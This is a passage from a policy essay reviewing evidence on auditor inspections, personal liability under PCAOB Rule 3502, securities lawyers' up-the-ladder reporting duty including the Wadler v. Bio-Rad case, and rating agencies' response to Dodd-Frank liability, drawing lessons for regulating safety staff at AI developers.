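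The published article reports similar figures, with employees accounting for 17% of cases and auditors for 10%. Dyck and colleagues' summary of that version does not repeat the comparison between 35% and 50%. But according to Coates and Srinivasan, the published article found that the auditors' share rose from 6% before the Act to 24% after it, while the SEC's share rose from 5% to 10%. The improvement therefore does not depend only on the working paper's definition of a mandate.

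It is less clear that the Act caused it. Many companies had new auditors after Andersen's collapse, and a new auditor has good reason to expose problems its predecessor missed. Every auditor had also just watched a competitor collapse. The period after the Act was short, and many of the frauds that came to light in it had begun under the old rules.

The study also can't count the frauds that auditors prevent, though prevention is a gatekeeper's best work. If an auditor refuses to approve false figures and the company quietly corrects them before publication, researchers have no fraud to record. The shares cover only who exposed the frauds that got through, so they probably understate how much auditors do to stop fraud.

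Employees who exposed a fraud usually suffered for it. In the published article, 82% of the employees identified by name had lost their jobs, quit under duress or seen their responsibilities change significantly. The exception was employees who could bring a qui tam suit, in which someone who exposes fraud against the government receives part of the money recovered. These suits are common in healthcare because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the healthcare frauds, compared with 14% in industries where such suits were not available.

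Healthcare differs from other industries, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. Still, the authors found no sign that rewards led to more frivolous suits, and they favoured extending them to corporate fraud. Congress did so in 2010, when it offered SEC whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in large cases. This would be harder to copy for unreleased AI models, because an engineer who stops a dangerous release also prevents the harm that would have led to a large sum to collect. Someone else would have to fund the reward.

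### Whether inspections improved audits

Coates and Srinivasan discuss work by Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox, who followed 1,233 small audit firms and found that 607 stopped auditing public companies after the Act. The firms that left had done poorer work than those that stayed. Their clients' new auditors were more likely than the departing firms had been to warn that a company might not survive, which managers usually dislike. DeFond and Lennox attribute the departures to the threat of inspection. These findings suggest that a regulator can improve a profession partly by driving out weak members.

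But those firms faced all the Act's other changes at the same time. Phillip Lamoreaux avoided much of this problem in a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States. The Act covered these companies wherever they were based, but some governments refused to let PCAOB inspectors in. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might not survive, and reported more weaknesses in controls, than auditors it could not inspect. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings. Countries that refused inspectors may differ in other ways, but this is better evidence for inspection itself than comparing the years before and after 2002.

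Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020) compared companies whose auditors' inspections began at different times. Investors reacted more strongly to a company's earnings announcements once inspections of its auditor had started, which suggests that investors found the figures more credible.

The public reports that follow an inspection seem to influence clients less. Coates and Srinivasan cite a finding that companies did not switch auditors in response to these reports. One explanation is that the most serious criticisms of an audit firm's internal procedures stay confidential if the firm fixes the problems within a year. The improvement therefore probably comes more from what inspectors can make a firm do than from the firm's fear of losing clients.

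Inspections also give firms a reason to find out what inspectors will look at. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to examine, and its auditors then revised some of their files. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million over this and its auditors' cheating on training exams.

### Why it is hard to credit any one duty

Research on the Act as a whole is encouraging, but the evidence that the Act caused the improvements is weak. Restatements rose sharply after 2002 and then fell. The share of companies whose auditors gave a negative opinion on their internal controls dropped from 16.9% in 2005 to 2.4% in 2010. Coates and Srinivasan conclude that research has not established whether the Act's benefits exceed its costs.

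The main difficulty for researchers is that almost every large American company came under the new rules, which leaves no similar group for comparison. Stock exchanges also changed their own rules at about the same time, the SEC got more money and pursued larger companies, and investors had just seen the damage false accounts could do. Even if the Act caused an improvement, researchers cannot easily tell how much came from inspectors and how much from independent audit committees or the ban on consulting.

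Section 404 is a partial exception, because companies worth less than $75 million did not have to comply at first. Peter Iliev compared companies just above that limit with companies just below it. The companies above it reported earnings more conservatively in 2004, and since the two groups were otherwise alike, section 404 is the likely cause. The result may not apply to much larger companies.

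Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that after 2002 companies managed their earnings less through accounting adjustments and more through real business decisions, such as cutting research spending to meet a target. An auditor can challenge a false number but has no standing to object to a real spending cut. If professional duties are tied to particular tests, AI developers could similarly move risky decisions to areas the tests do not cover.

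The reformed profession did badly in the financial crisis. Deloitte approved the accounts of the investment bank Bear Stearns on 28 January 2008, and the bank failed on 14 March. A court-appointed examiner of Lehman Brothers' collapse found enough evidence to argue that EY had failed to meet professional standards. EY had known that Lehman was using temporary transactions to make its debts look smaller but had not questioned its failure to disclose them. However, Coates and Srinivasan cite evidence that small and mid-sized banks with specialist auditors were less likely to fail.

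### Making individual auditors answerable

A penalty against an audit firm may barely affect the partner who ran the bad audit. Lawmakers have tried to change this by making partners put their names to their audits, on the theory that people are more careful when others can trace a failure to them.

Britain has required the lead partner to sign the audit report by name since 2009. Joseph Carcello and Chan Li (2013) found that companies' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulation after the change and that auditors qualified their opinions more often. Audit fees also rose. But the requirement took effect during the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons for caution. Allen Blay and colleagues (2014) found no clear improvement after a similar change in the Netherlands.

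Since 2017, American audit firms have had to name the partner in charge of each audit in a public filing. Lauren Cunningham and colleagues (2019) compared audits affected by this rule with several control groups and found little evidence that it changed audit quality or fees. The British and American results could both be right, since signing a document may feel weightier than being named in a database. Partners at large American firms already answered to the PCAOB, the SEC and their employers, so naming them publicly may have added little. On this evidence, putting a safety engineer's name on an AI model's test report would be easy but would probably have little effect unless a bad report had consequences.

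Under Rule 3502, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) can punish individuals who contribute to their firm's violations, including by fining them or banning them from auditing public companies. The board first proposed the rule in 2004 with a negligence standard, but adopted it in 2005 with a recklessness standard after auditors objected. As a result, when a firm broke the rules through negligence, the board could not use Rule 3502 to punish the people responsible unless they had been reckless.

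In June 2024 the board voted to move to a negligence standard, and the SEC approved the change that August. The PCAOB (2024) explained that in many cases several people shared responsibility for a firm's quality controls, and no single person's failure to act had been reckless. For example, three partners might each assume that another is checking whether the firm's auditors own shares in its clients. The firm would have been careless, but it might be impossible to show that any of the three ignored an obvious danger. Under a negligence standard, the board can ask what each should reasonably have done. AI developers often divide safety work among teams in much the same way.

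The rule still applies only to individuals who contributed "directly and substantially" to the firm's violation. This protects someone who played a minor part in a group decision, but an auditor is not excused merely because colleagues also contributed to the violation or could have stopped it.

Opponents argued that the change would do little good, because the SEC and state regulators could already punish negligent auditors. The board replied that another regulator looking for the same conduct makes detection more likely. It also described the change as modest, which seems right. Rule 3502 is therefore a poor test of what personal liability would do in a field that has none.

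Commenters also feared that the rule would make auditors spend more time protecting themselves, collaborate less and speak less openly to inspectors. One PCAOB member worried that it could lead to charges against junior staff, worsen a shortage of accountants and push small firms out of public company audits. The board answered that it would target unreasonable conduct, not errors of judgement, and would use discretion in choosing cases. That may not reassure junior auditors, who have to trust future board members to use their discretion in the same way.

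One commenter also said that partners in charge of quality control often lack the power to set strategy or allocate staff. The board insisted that it should still be able to charge such a partner for failing to take reasonable care. The commenter's objection would be even stronger for AI safety staff, who may not control the time available for testing or the release date. A fair negligence rule would have to judge them by what they could have done with the authority they had.

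### What the reforms cost

Large companies in the Fortune 1000 spent an average of $5.9 million to comply with section 404 in its first year, according to a survey that Coates and Srinivasan cite. Costs fell by 15% to 40% in the second year as companies and auditors learned what to do. They fell again after 2007, when the PCAOB let auditors focus on the most important controls and drop some time-consuming checks.

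Small companies paid less in dollars but more in proportion to their size. Iliev found that section 404 raised audit fees by 86% for companies near the $75 million limit. For the average company in that group, worth about $135 million, the increase was roughly $528,000, or 0.4% of its market value. When the SEC postponed the requirement for the smallest companies, their share prices rose, so investors apparently thought the costs exceeded the benefits. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted these companies from needing an auditor's opinion on their controls.

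Critics also blamed the Act for making companies more timid, since their investment fell compared with that of British and Canadian firms. However, Ana Albuquerque and Julie Zhu found that the decline had begun by 1999 and was just as large at small companies that section 404 did not cover.

Companies viewed auditors' opinions on their controls more favourably than the political debate suggested. In a 2013 survey by Congress's audit agency, 80% of respondents thought the auditor's opinion had improved their controls, but only 46% thought it helped prevent and detect fraud. Only a quarter of the companies approached replied.

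### Wirecard

EY approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for about a decade. In June 2020, it refused to approve the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm the existence of €1.9 billion supposedly held in trust accounts in the Philippines. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later.

The speed of the collapse shows how much power an auditor has once it refuses to sign. But by then others had done much to expose Wirecard. The Financial Times had been publishing evidence of false accounting since early 2019, with help from a whistleblower who had worked in the company's legal department. The German financial regulator had responded by restricting bets against Wirecard's shares and filing a criminal complaint against the journalists. The newspaper later reported that for three years EY had not asked a Singapore bank directly whether it held large sums for Wirecard,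 relying instead on documents from a trustee and the company.

German law already required individual auditors to sign their reports, but that did not prevent this failure. The penalties did not come until 2023, when Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000, banned it from taking on new audits of listed companies and other important clients for two years, and fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. The prospect of such fines might not have deterred an auditor who also considered the chance that the fraud would never be discovered.

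### American inspections in 2026

In August 2026 the PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections of the six largest audit firms. The main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give these figures:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
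| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

A deficient audit does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong. Inspectors also choose most of the audits they review because they look risky, so the deficiency rates are not estimates for all of a firm's work.

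EY credits its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, is sceptical. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculated that the combined rate for the four biggest firms would have been 17% if the trend since 2022 had continued, but it was 8%. He considers it plausible that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings after firms challenged them. One of his reasons is that the board approved the firms' reports over two months instead of all at once.

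Kramer acknowledges that this is speculation, since the process is confidential. The two smaller firms in the table also improved sharply, which is some evidence against favouritism towards the four largest firms, though inspectors could have become more lenient with everyone. Outsiders cannot tell whether audits improved or inspections became more lenient, which is the kind of problem the public inspection record was supposed to solve.

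The suspicion has a political background. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. The board plans to spend $350 million in 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*), down from a budget of $362.1 million for 2026 (PCAOB, 2025).

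The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to concentrate on audit firms' systems of quality control and use individual audits mainly to check how those systems work. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, he argued that Andersen had failed as a system, because responsibility was too spread out for the right accounting answer to prevail even when people knew it. Bass's experience fits that explanation. However, a firm can have excellent procedures on paper and still approve false accounts. Logothetis has promised to keep reviewing individual audits, but whether those reviews catch such failures will depend largely on how many audits inspectors examine and how they choose them.

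The board is also loosening some of the rules on those systems. In June it proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control, as Corso (2026) reported in *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. The amended standard takes effect on 15 December 2026.

Rule 3502 keeps its negligence standard, but enforcement has weakened. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, and its financial penalties fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). The board now intends to concentrate on "significant violations" and may leave more cases to the SEC. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan*, one member argued that the SEC can act faster, because an appeal usually suspends a PCAOB penalty until the SEC decides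 otherwise. If the SEC does not take up the cases the PCAOB leaves, auditors will have less reason to fear breaching their duty, even though it is stricter than it was in 2023.

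## Corporate lawyers and the duty to report up the ladder

American securities lawyers already have a duty to escalate, similar to one that a reformer might design for AI safety staff. A lawyer who finds strong evidence of a serious violation at a listed company must tell its senior managers and, if they do not deal with it, its directors. The duty covers both in-house and outside lawyers. The SEC can seek fines against lawyers who breach the duty or ban them from practising before it, but by 2022 it had never brought a case for a breach.

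The SEC first announced such a duty in 1981, in a case against two lawyers whose client had published misleading statements about its earnings. It did not punish them, because professional standards were unclear, but it said that in future lawyers would have to act promptly if a client kept breaking disclosure rules, possibly including going to the board. The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2002) recounts that the private bar strongly opposed this standard, and that the agency's general counsel later doubted it had the time or expertise to write a code of conduct for lawyers. After Enron, a group of law professors asked the SEC to require escalation, and its general counsel replied that Congress should make such a change. Senator John Edwards learned of the exchange and sponsored what became section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which gave the SEC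 180 days to write the rule.

Lawyers' organisations lobbied against section 307, arguing that the states could deal with lawyers' misconduct. Cramton, Cohen and Koniak (2004), in *Legal and Ethical Duties of Lawyers after Sarbanes-Oxley*, think Congress had good reason to doubt this. In August 2001, a few months before Enron's frauds came to light, the American Bar Association had again refused to let lawyers disclose substantial frauds that clients had used their services to commit.

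### How the duty works

The SEC's rules, known as Part 205, took effect in August 2003. They cover lawyers who represent a company before the SEC or advise it on securities law in connection with its filings. They don't cover someone with a law degree who works in the company's sales department.

A lawyer must report when there is credible evidence that would make it unreasonable for a prudent and competent lawyer not to conclude that a material violation is "reasonably likely" (SEC, 2012). The violation can be past, current or about to happen. It can be a breach of securities law, of the duties that managers and directors owe the company, or of a similar law.

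The SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003) defines "reasonably likely" as more than a mere possibility but not necessarily more likely than not. A lawyer who thinks there is a 40% chance of fraud may therefore have to report it. The SEC takes into account the lawyer's experience and the time available, and does not expect lawyers to report gossip. Nearly all the practising lawyers who commented wanted the duty to begin only when a lawyer actually believed there was a violation. That would have let lawyers avoid the duty by not thinking hard about the evidence, and the SEC rejected the threshold as too high.

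Suppose a lawyer working on a company's annual report finds invoices for sales that seem never to have happened. The lawyer must immediately tell the chief legal officer, and may also tell the chief executive. A junior lawyer can usually satisfy the duty by telling a supervising lawyer, who must then take it further. The chief legal officer must look into the evidence and tell the lawyer the outcome.

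The lawyer must then judge whether the company has responded appropriately within a reasonable time. A response is appropriate if the lawyer reasonably believes either that no violation occurred or that the company has taken suitable steps to stop and remedy it. The chief legal officer's word is relevant but not enough, because otherwise a company could end the matter by having that officer deny the violation without investigating.

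A company can also respond by having another lawyer review the evidence, with the consent of the board or a suitable committee of directors. It must then either substantially carry out that lawyer's recommendations or be advised by the lawyer that it has a "colorable", or arguable, defence. Cramton and colleagues think it is a mistake to bring this idea from litigation into ordinary legal advice. A company can have an arguable defence for something that is probably illegal. If AI law copied this provision, a developer could answer an engineer's warning by finding an expert who considered the release defensible, without making the model safer.

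If the executives' response is inadequate, the lawyer must take the evidence to the board's audit committee, to another committee of independent directors or, if the company has neither, to the full board. A lawyer who reasonably believes that telling the executives would be futile can go to the directors first. If the directors do not respond appropriately either, the lawyer must explain to them and the executives why the response is inadequate. The lawyer is not required to do anything more, and the company can carry on.

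### Telling the SEC

Part 205 allows a lawyer to give the SEC confidential information without the company's consent, but never requires it. The lawyer must reasonably believe that disclosure is necessary for one of three purposes:

- to prevent a material violation likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors;
- to stop the company from committing perjury or deceiving the SEC in an investigation or administrative proceeding;
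- to repair the consequences of a violation that caused, or may cause, such an injury and in which the company used the lawyer's services.

Even this permission can conflict with state rules on client confidentiality. Jennifer Pacella's *Conflicted Counselors* (2016) counted 18 states, plus Washington, D.C., that did not permit the same disclosures. The SEC maintains that its rules override conflicting state rules, and Part 205 protects lawyers from state discipline if they comply with it in good faith. Bar authorities in Washington State and California disputed the SEC's position soon after it adopted the rule. States license lawyers, so a cautious lawyer might stay silent even if a court would eventually side with the SEC.

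AI engineers are not subject to state bar rules, but they usually sign confidentiality agreements. A law that merely allowed them to tell a regulator about a danger could leave them with a similar doubt about whether they can safely do so, unless it clearly overrode those agreements.

### Noisy withdrawal

The SEC's original proposal, in 2002, went further. Its "noisy withdrawal" rule would in some circumstances have required an outside lawyer whose warnings the company had ignored to resign, notify the SEC of the resignation and disown any tainted documents. In-house lawyers would have had to notify the SEC but not resign.

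Requiring notice to the SEC when a lawyer resigned would have brought lawyers much closer to Kraakman's gatekeeper. A lawyer who resigns quietly withholds a service, but the company can hire another who knows nothing of the problem. Notice to the SEC would have made hiring a replacement less useful to the company.

Many lawyers objected that clients would stop being candid. Managers might not ask for legal advice about a doubtful transaction, or might avoid an internal investigation, if they knew a lawyer could alert the regulator. Some violations would go undiscovered, including ones a trusted lawyer could have talked the client out of. Bar associations, law firms and the Conference of Chief Justices, which represents the heads of the state courts, all opposed the proposal.

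Three law professors, Koniak, Cramton and Cohen (2002), replied that a noisy withdrawal rule would require little that was new. Every state already required lawyers to withdraw if continuing would assist a client's crime or fraud, and virtually all allowed them to make the withdrawal "noisy" by announcing it and disowning tainted documents. The professors expected noisy withdrawals to be rare and thought the rule would be useful mainly as a threat. A board would have a strong reason to stop illegal conduct if everyone knew that the lawyers would otherwise have to leave noisily, while nobody would be warned if they could leave quietly. The professors also wanted replacement lawyers to be required to ask about earlier reports.

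Their reply is persuasive about clients who already knew that a lawyer might speak out. But a client may confide in a lawyer who can choose whether to disclose and be more guarded with one who must, so the existing state rules do not show how much a compulsory rule would reduce candour. Safety staff at AI companies also rely on colleagues to tell them about odd results, and those colleagues might share less with someone who would have to alert a regulator.

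The SEC postponed the decision in January 2003 and asked for comments on an alternative that would have required the company to disclose the lawyer's withdrawal. By 2022 it had adopted neither version. It may have lost the power to adopt either one under section 307, since the 180-day deadline passed in January 2003.

### The special committee

A company can make reporting simpler for its lawyers by setting up a qualified legal compliance committee. The committee must include at least one member of the audit committee and two or more other directors who do not work for the company. A lawyer who reports to it has met the rule's requirements and does not need to judge the company's response. The committee decides whether to investigate, recommends a response, and can notify the SEC if the company does not carry it out.

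The SEC's *Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Reinstatement without Change* (2025) estimates that only about 346 of the 11,484 companies and investment funds subject to the rules, or 3%, have such a committee or will establish one. The SEC based this estimate on company filings from between January 2021 and September 2024 that mentioned a committee. Koniak and colleagues had thought it highly likely that many or most companies would set one up.

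One likely reason is that the committee would have spared lawyers from having to make a noisy withdrawal, but the SEC did not adopt that requirement, so the advantage disappeared. Directors may also have been reluctant to take on the responsibility. At most companies, then, a lawyer who is unhappy with the response to a report still has to decide whether to confront the board.

### Nearly 20 years without a case

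SEC commissioner Allison Herren Lee (2022) noted in *Remarks by Commissioner Lee at PLI’s Corporate Governance* that the agency had never brought a case finding a breach of the up-the-ladder rule. She suggested that a rule nobody enforces may be "no rule at all". The SEC may have acted since then, but one or two cases would hardly change the risk for a lawyer who stays silent.

The rule's design makes breaches hard to find. The 2002 proposal would have required lawyers to keep records of their reports and the replies, but the SEC dropped that requirement. No inspector reviews lawyers' files the way the PCAOB reviews auditors' files, and investors cannot sue under Part 205 because only the SEC can enforce it. Attorney-client privilege is another obstacle, since it generally keeps legal advice from investigators unless the client waives it. In their 2022 reply to Lee, *“Minimum Standards” for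 Lawyers Practicing Before the SEC*, the corporate lawyers Halper, Hogan and colleagues doubt that the SEC could evaluate legal advice without invading this privilege.

State discipline does not fill the gap. Cramton and colleagues knew of only a few cases in which a state bar had disciplined a big-firm securities lawyer who had not already been convicted of a crime. Lee said that state bars lack the resources, and may lack the expertise, to judge advice given to public companies. She also described cases in which lawyers' reckless advice had protected executives from punishment, because the executives could say they had relied on it.

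A rule can still change behaviour without prosecutions. A lawyer who dreads confronting the chief executive can say that the law leaves no choice, and a chief executive who knows this may take an early warning more seriously. Some lawyers might also comply even if the risk of punishment were tiny, because losing the right to practise before the SEC would be so damaging. In 2003 the American Bar Association amended its model ethics rules to mirror the duties under Sarbanes-Oxley, so lawyers may now also learn to escalate as part of ordinary good practice.

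Evidence that lawyers escalated more is much harder to find. In its 2025 notice, the SEC says it believes that lawyers report violations within companies and calls this "usual and customary", but it was estimating paperwork costs, not counting reports. If the practice is customary because lawyers would have escalated anyway, the rule changed little. Congress's audit agency could count auditors' reports of illegal acts because they went to the SEC. Lawyers' reports normally stay inside the company, so outsiders cannot readily compare their number before and after 2003.

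### Sanford Wadler and Bio-Rad

Sanford Wadler was the general counsel of Bio-Rad Laboratories, a California maker of medical and research products. The facts below come mostly from the Ninth Circuit's appeal ruling in *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories* (2019). Because a jury had believed Wadler, the judges had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to him.

In 2011 an outside lawyer told Bio-Rad's board that employees in Vietnam, Thailand and Russia had broken the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribing foreign officials and requires accurate books. The lawyer found warning signs in China but no improper payments. Wadler later spent months trying to obtain missing Chinese sales documents. A colleague thought the first complete set showed bribery, and Wadler testified that the chief executive, Norman Schwartz, refused to act on it. Of about 160 further sets, 30% matched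 a scheme an employee had described, in which staff added free products to shipments that did not appear in the official count.

Wadler was Bio-Rad's general counsel, the person its other lawyers would normally have reported to. In February 2013 he wrote to the audit committee that he believed there had been serious and prolonged violations in China. He also believed senior managers must have known, so he had not discussed the memo with them. He recommended an investigation and said the company should inform the government and its auditors.

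The committee let Wadler hire the law firm Davis Polk to investigate. On 20 February the committee's chairman told Schwartz about the memo. Two days later, Schwartz told the head of human resources that Wadler had been acting "a little bizarre lately" and that he might put Wadler on leave. By March, Schwartz thought Wadler had to stay until the company settled with the government over the other countries. On 4 June Davis Polk reported that it had found no evidence of violations in China. Schwartz fired Wadler three days later.

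Bio-Rad paid the government $55 million over Vietnam, Thailand and Russia but nothing over China, so Wadler may have been wrong about bribery there. But the committee's chairman testified that Wadler had done "a terrific job" by raising his concerns, and the laws he sued under protect people who report reasonable suspicions, even mistaken ones. Without that protection, a duty to report early would put people at risk whenever an investigation found nothing.

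Wadler sued in 2015. Bio-Rad said it had dismissed him for poor performance and bad relations with managers, and that he had written the memo to protect his job.

Just before trial, Bio-Rad tried to end the case by invoking lawyers' duty of confidentiality. According to the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Exclude* (2017), the company sought to exclude virtually all the evidence Wadler might rely on, including testimony based on what he had learned as general counsel. The SEC (2017) filed a brief supporting Wadler, and the court denied the request. Presnell on Privileges' *Despite Privilege, GC May Pursue Whistleblower Retaliation Suit under SOX and Dodd–Frank* (2017) reports that the judge held that Sarbanes-Oxley overrode California's strict confidentiality rules. Bio-Rad had also given up privilege over some of the material by including it in a presentation to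 government agencies. An AI developer could try the same tactic against an engineer whose proof of retaliation depended on secret test results.

The jury found for Wadler on all three of his claims, under Sarbanes-Oxley, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and California law. It awarded $2.96 million for lost earnings and $5 million in punitive damages. Dodd-Frank doubled the award for lost earnings, bringing the total to $10.92 million plus interest.

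In February 2019, the Ninth Circuit threw out two of the three verdicts. Wadler lost the extra $2.96 million because the Supreme Court had ruled in 2018 that Dodd-Frank does not protect people who report only internally. He had done what an up-the-ladder rule requires, but he would also have had to tell the SEC to qualify for the stronger protection. A lawyer in a state that forbids such disclosure might have to break the state's ethics rules to qualify.

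The Ninth Circuit overturned the Sarbanes-Oxley verdict because the trial judge had misdescribed which reports the Act protects. The Act bans retaliation against people who report certain frauds or breaches of SEC rules, but the court held that the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act is not an SEC rule because it is a statute. The judges thought a properly instructed jury could still find for Wadler, since falsifying a company's books also breaks an SEC rule. They left the trial court to decide whether to hold a new trial. They upheld the verdict under California law, so Bio-Rad still had to pay $7.96 million plus interest, more than five years after Wadler's dismissal.

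Wadler lost $2.96 million in earnings, more than the $2 million that retaliation cost the engineer in the earlier invented example. In that example, the threat of a sanction was enough reason to report only if the chance of being punished for silence was above 80%. For securities lawyers, nearly two decades without a case suggest that the chance is close to zero. Those who report up must have other reasons, such as conscience, professional pride or fear of being blamed for the fraud. Compensation may reassure some of them, but only if they can afford to wait years for it.

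Part 205 offers a dismissed lawyer little help. Lawyers who think a company fired them for reporting may tell the board, but in Wadler's case the board already had the memo. The duty to report is also broader than the protection in Sarbanes-Oxley, since a lawyer may have to report bribery as a material violation even when it breaks no SEC rule. An AI law could avoid this mismatch by protecting every report it requires, including internal ones.

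## Credit rating agencies and the cost of liability

Securities lawyers can neglect their duty to report with almost no risk of punishment. Credit rating agencies faced a more serious threat in July 2010, when Congress exposed them to lawsuits over ratings quoted in documents that issuers file with the SEC. The agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings, and sales of some new securities stalled. The SEC gave way almost immediately.

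### How the agencies failed before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. The three largest agencies are S&P, Moody's and Fitch. S&P's scale runs from AAA, the safest grade, down to D, for default. Bonds rated BBB- or higher count as investment grade, and anything lower is speculative. Some investors are not allowed to hold speculative bonds, so a company whose rating drops below BBB- usually pays more to borrow.

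According to *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015), rating agencies charged investors until 1974, then switched to charging borrowers, partly because photocopiers let investors share reports without paying. Regulators also wrote ratings into their rules, so borrowers had reasons to buy a rating even if investors doubted its quality. Competition seems to have made the agencies more lenient. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that the quality of ratings from Moody's and S&P fell as Fitch won more business.

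The worst failures were in structured finance. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages and sell claims on the payments, and holders of the safest claims were paid first. Agencies gave many of these claims AAA ratings even when the homeowners were risky borrowers, because they assumed that not too many would default at once. When house prices fell across the country, too many defaulted at once. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating.

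Investors had little chance of recovering their losses from the agencies, which had persuaded courts that ratings were opinions protected as free speech. A plaintiff therefore had to prove that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was accurate.

From 1982, the SEC's Rule 436(g) also exempted recognised rating agencies from the liability that other experts, such as auditors, face under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. Under that section, investors can sue experts over materially false work that they let an issuer cite in a registration statement, the document it files before selling securities to the public. The experts must pay unless they can prove that they investigated reasonably.

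### The refusal of July 2010

Section 939G of the Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's main response to the financial crisis, cancelled Rule 436(g) from 22 July 2010. An issuer that disclosed a rating in a registration statement then generally needed the rating agency's consent to name it as an expert, which the agencies refused to give.

Most companies selling ordinary bonds could leave the rating out. They could also still mention ratings for certain disclosure purposes without consent, according to a memo by the law firm Paul Weiss. But issuers of asset-backed securities, which pay investors from a pool of loans, had to disclose a rating under the SEC's Regulation AB if the sale depended on it. They could not do so without the agency's consent.

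Ford Motor Credit, the carmaker's lending arm, was about to sell $1.08 billion of securities backed by car loans. According to American Banker's *Ford Pushes Through with Offering Despite Problems in ABS Market*, the sale fell through after S&P, Moody's, Fitch and a smaller agency, DBRS, withdrew their ratings from public offering documents. On 22 July, the day the law took effect, SEC staff sent Ford Credit a "no-action" letter promising not to recommend enforcement against any asset-backed issuer that left out the required ratings information. Ford completed the sale that month.

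The promise covered only sales that began before 24 January 2011. In a second letter to Ford Credit, on 23 November 2010, the SEC (2010) extended the promise "pending further notice". Its staff explained that the agencies were still refusing consent and that, without the extension, no one could sell asset-backed securities through a registered offering. The staff also wanted to preserve the protection that registration gives investors.

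Section 939G stayed in force, but the staff stopped enforcing the separate rule that issuers disclose ratings, so agencies could keep rating the securities without accepting expert liability. The relief, initially granted for six months, had lasted more than 11 years by January 2022, when Americans for Financial Reform's *Letters to Regulators* (2022) published a request from ten organisations and individuals that the SEC rescind it.

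The liability the agencies refused was fairly mild, since section 11 would have excused any agency that could prove it had investigated reasonably. They also lost little money by refusing, because issuers kept paying for ratings. The SEC backed down quickly, so nobody found out whether the agencies would have accepted the liability or lost business if it had held firm.

### Whether liability made ratings better

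Other parts of the Dodd-Frank Act applied whether or not an agency gave consent. Investors suing an agency for fraud could now proceed by alleging that it had knowingly or recklessly failed to conduct a reasonable investigation. The Act also made it easier for the SEC to penalise agencies, and let the SEC suspend or revoke an agency's registration for a class of securities that the agency had rated inaccurately.

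These penalties fall mainly on ratings that are too high. An agency may face a lawsuit if it gives an investment-grade rating to a company that soon defaults, but it is unlikely to face one for giving a speculative rating to a company that repays. An agency can therefore protect itself by investigating more carefully, or just by giving lower ratings.

Dimitrov and colleagues tested which of these happened. They collected 26,625 rating announcements on bonds issued by American non-financial companies from January 2006 to May 2012, and compared those made before 22 July 2010 with those made after. They adjusted for differences in the companies' debts, profits, size and share-price volatility.

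After the Act, the odds that a bond had a speculative rating were 1.19 times as high as before. The odds of a "false warning", meaning a speculative rating on a bond that does not default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Investors also seemed to learn less from downgrades. Before the Act, a company's bonds lost an average of 1.02% around a downgrade, compared with 0.65% afterwards. The average fall in its shares shrank from 2.46% to 1.25%. Bond prices reacted to upgrades much as before.

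The changes were largest in industries where Fitch had little business. The authors reason that Moody's and S&P had more future profit to protect there, and so more reason to guard their reputations. The odds of a speculative rating in those industries rose to 2.27 times their earlier level, while rating levels elsewhere did not change significantly.

This is decent evidence that the agencies became defensive, but the Act covered every agency at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. The economy was also recovering. Without adjustments for companies' improving finances, the average rating rose from BB+ to BBB-, and false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2% of ratings. The conclusion that agencies became harsher therefore depends on how good those adjustments were.

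The false-warning measure is also crude. Most risky bonds survive a year, so nearly every speculative rating counts as false. The results were similar with a two-year wait for default and when only ratings of B+ or lower counted. The weaker reaction to downgrades is more convincing evidence because it doesn't depend on this definition. Calmer markets might explain some of it, but then the reaction to upgrades should probably have shrunk too.

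A bigger limitation is that no bond in the sample defaulted within a year of receiving an investment-grade rating, so we cannot tell from the study whether the Act reduced the mistake Congress cared about most, rating dangerous securities as safe. The study also excludes structured finance, where that mistake had done the most damage.

Later research is more mixed. *The Game Changer*, a study in the Journal of Banking and Finance, examined companies near the line between speculative and investment grade. Such companies could buy a third rating, typically from Fitch, in the hope of being classified as investment grade. After the Act they were less likely to do so, and when S&P and Moody's disagreed about whether a company was investment grade, the third rating had much less effect on its borrowing costs. This favours the Act but does not contradict the finding that ratings became less informative.

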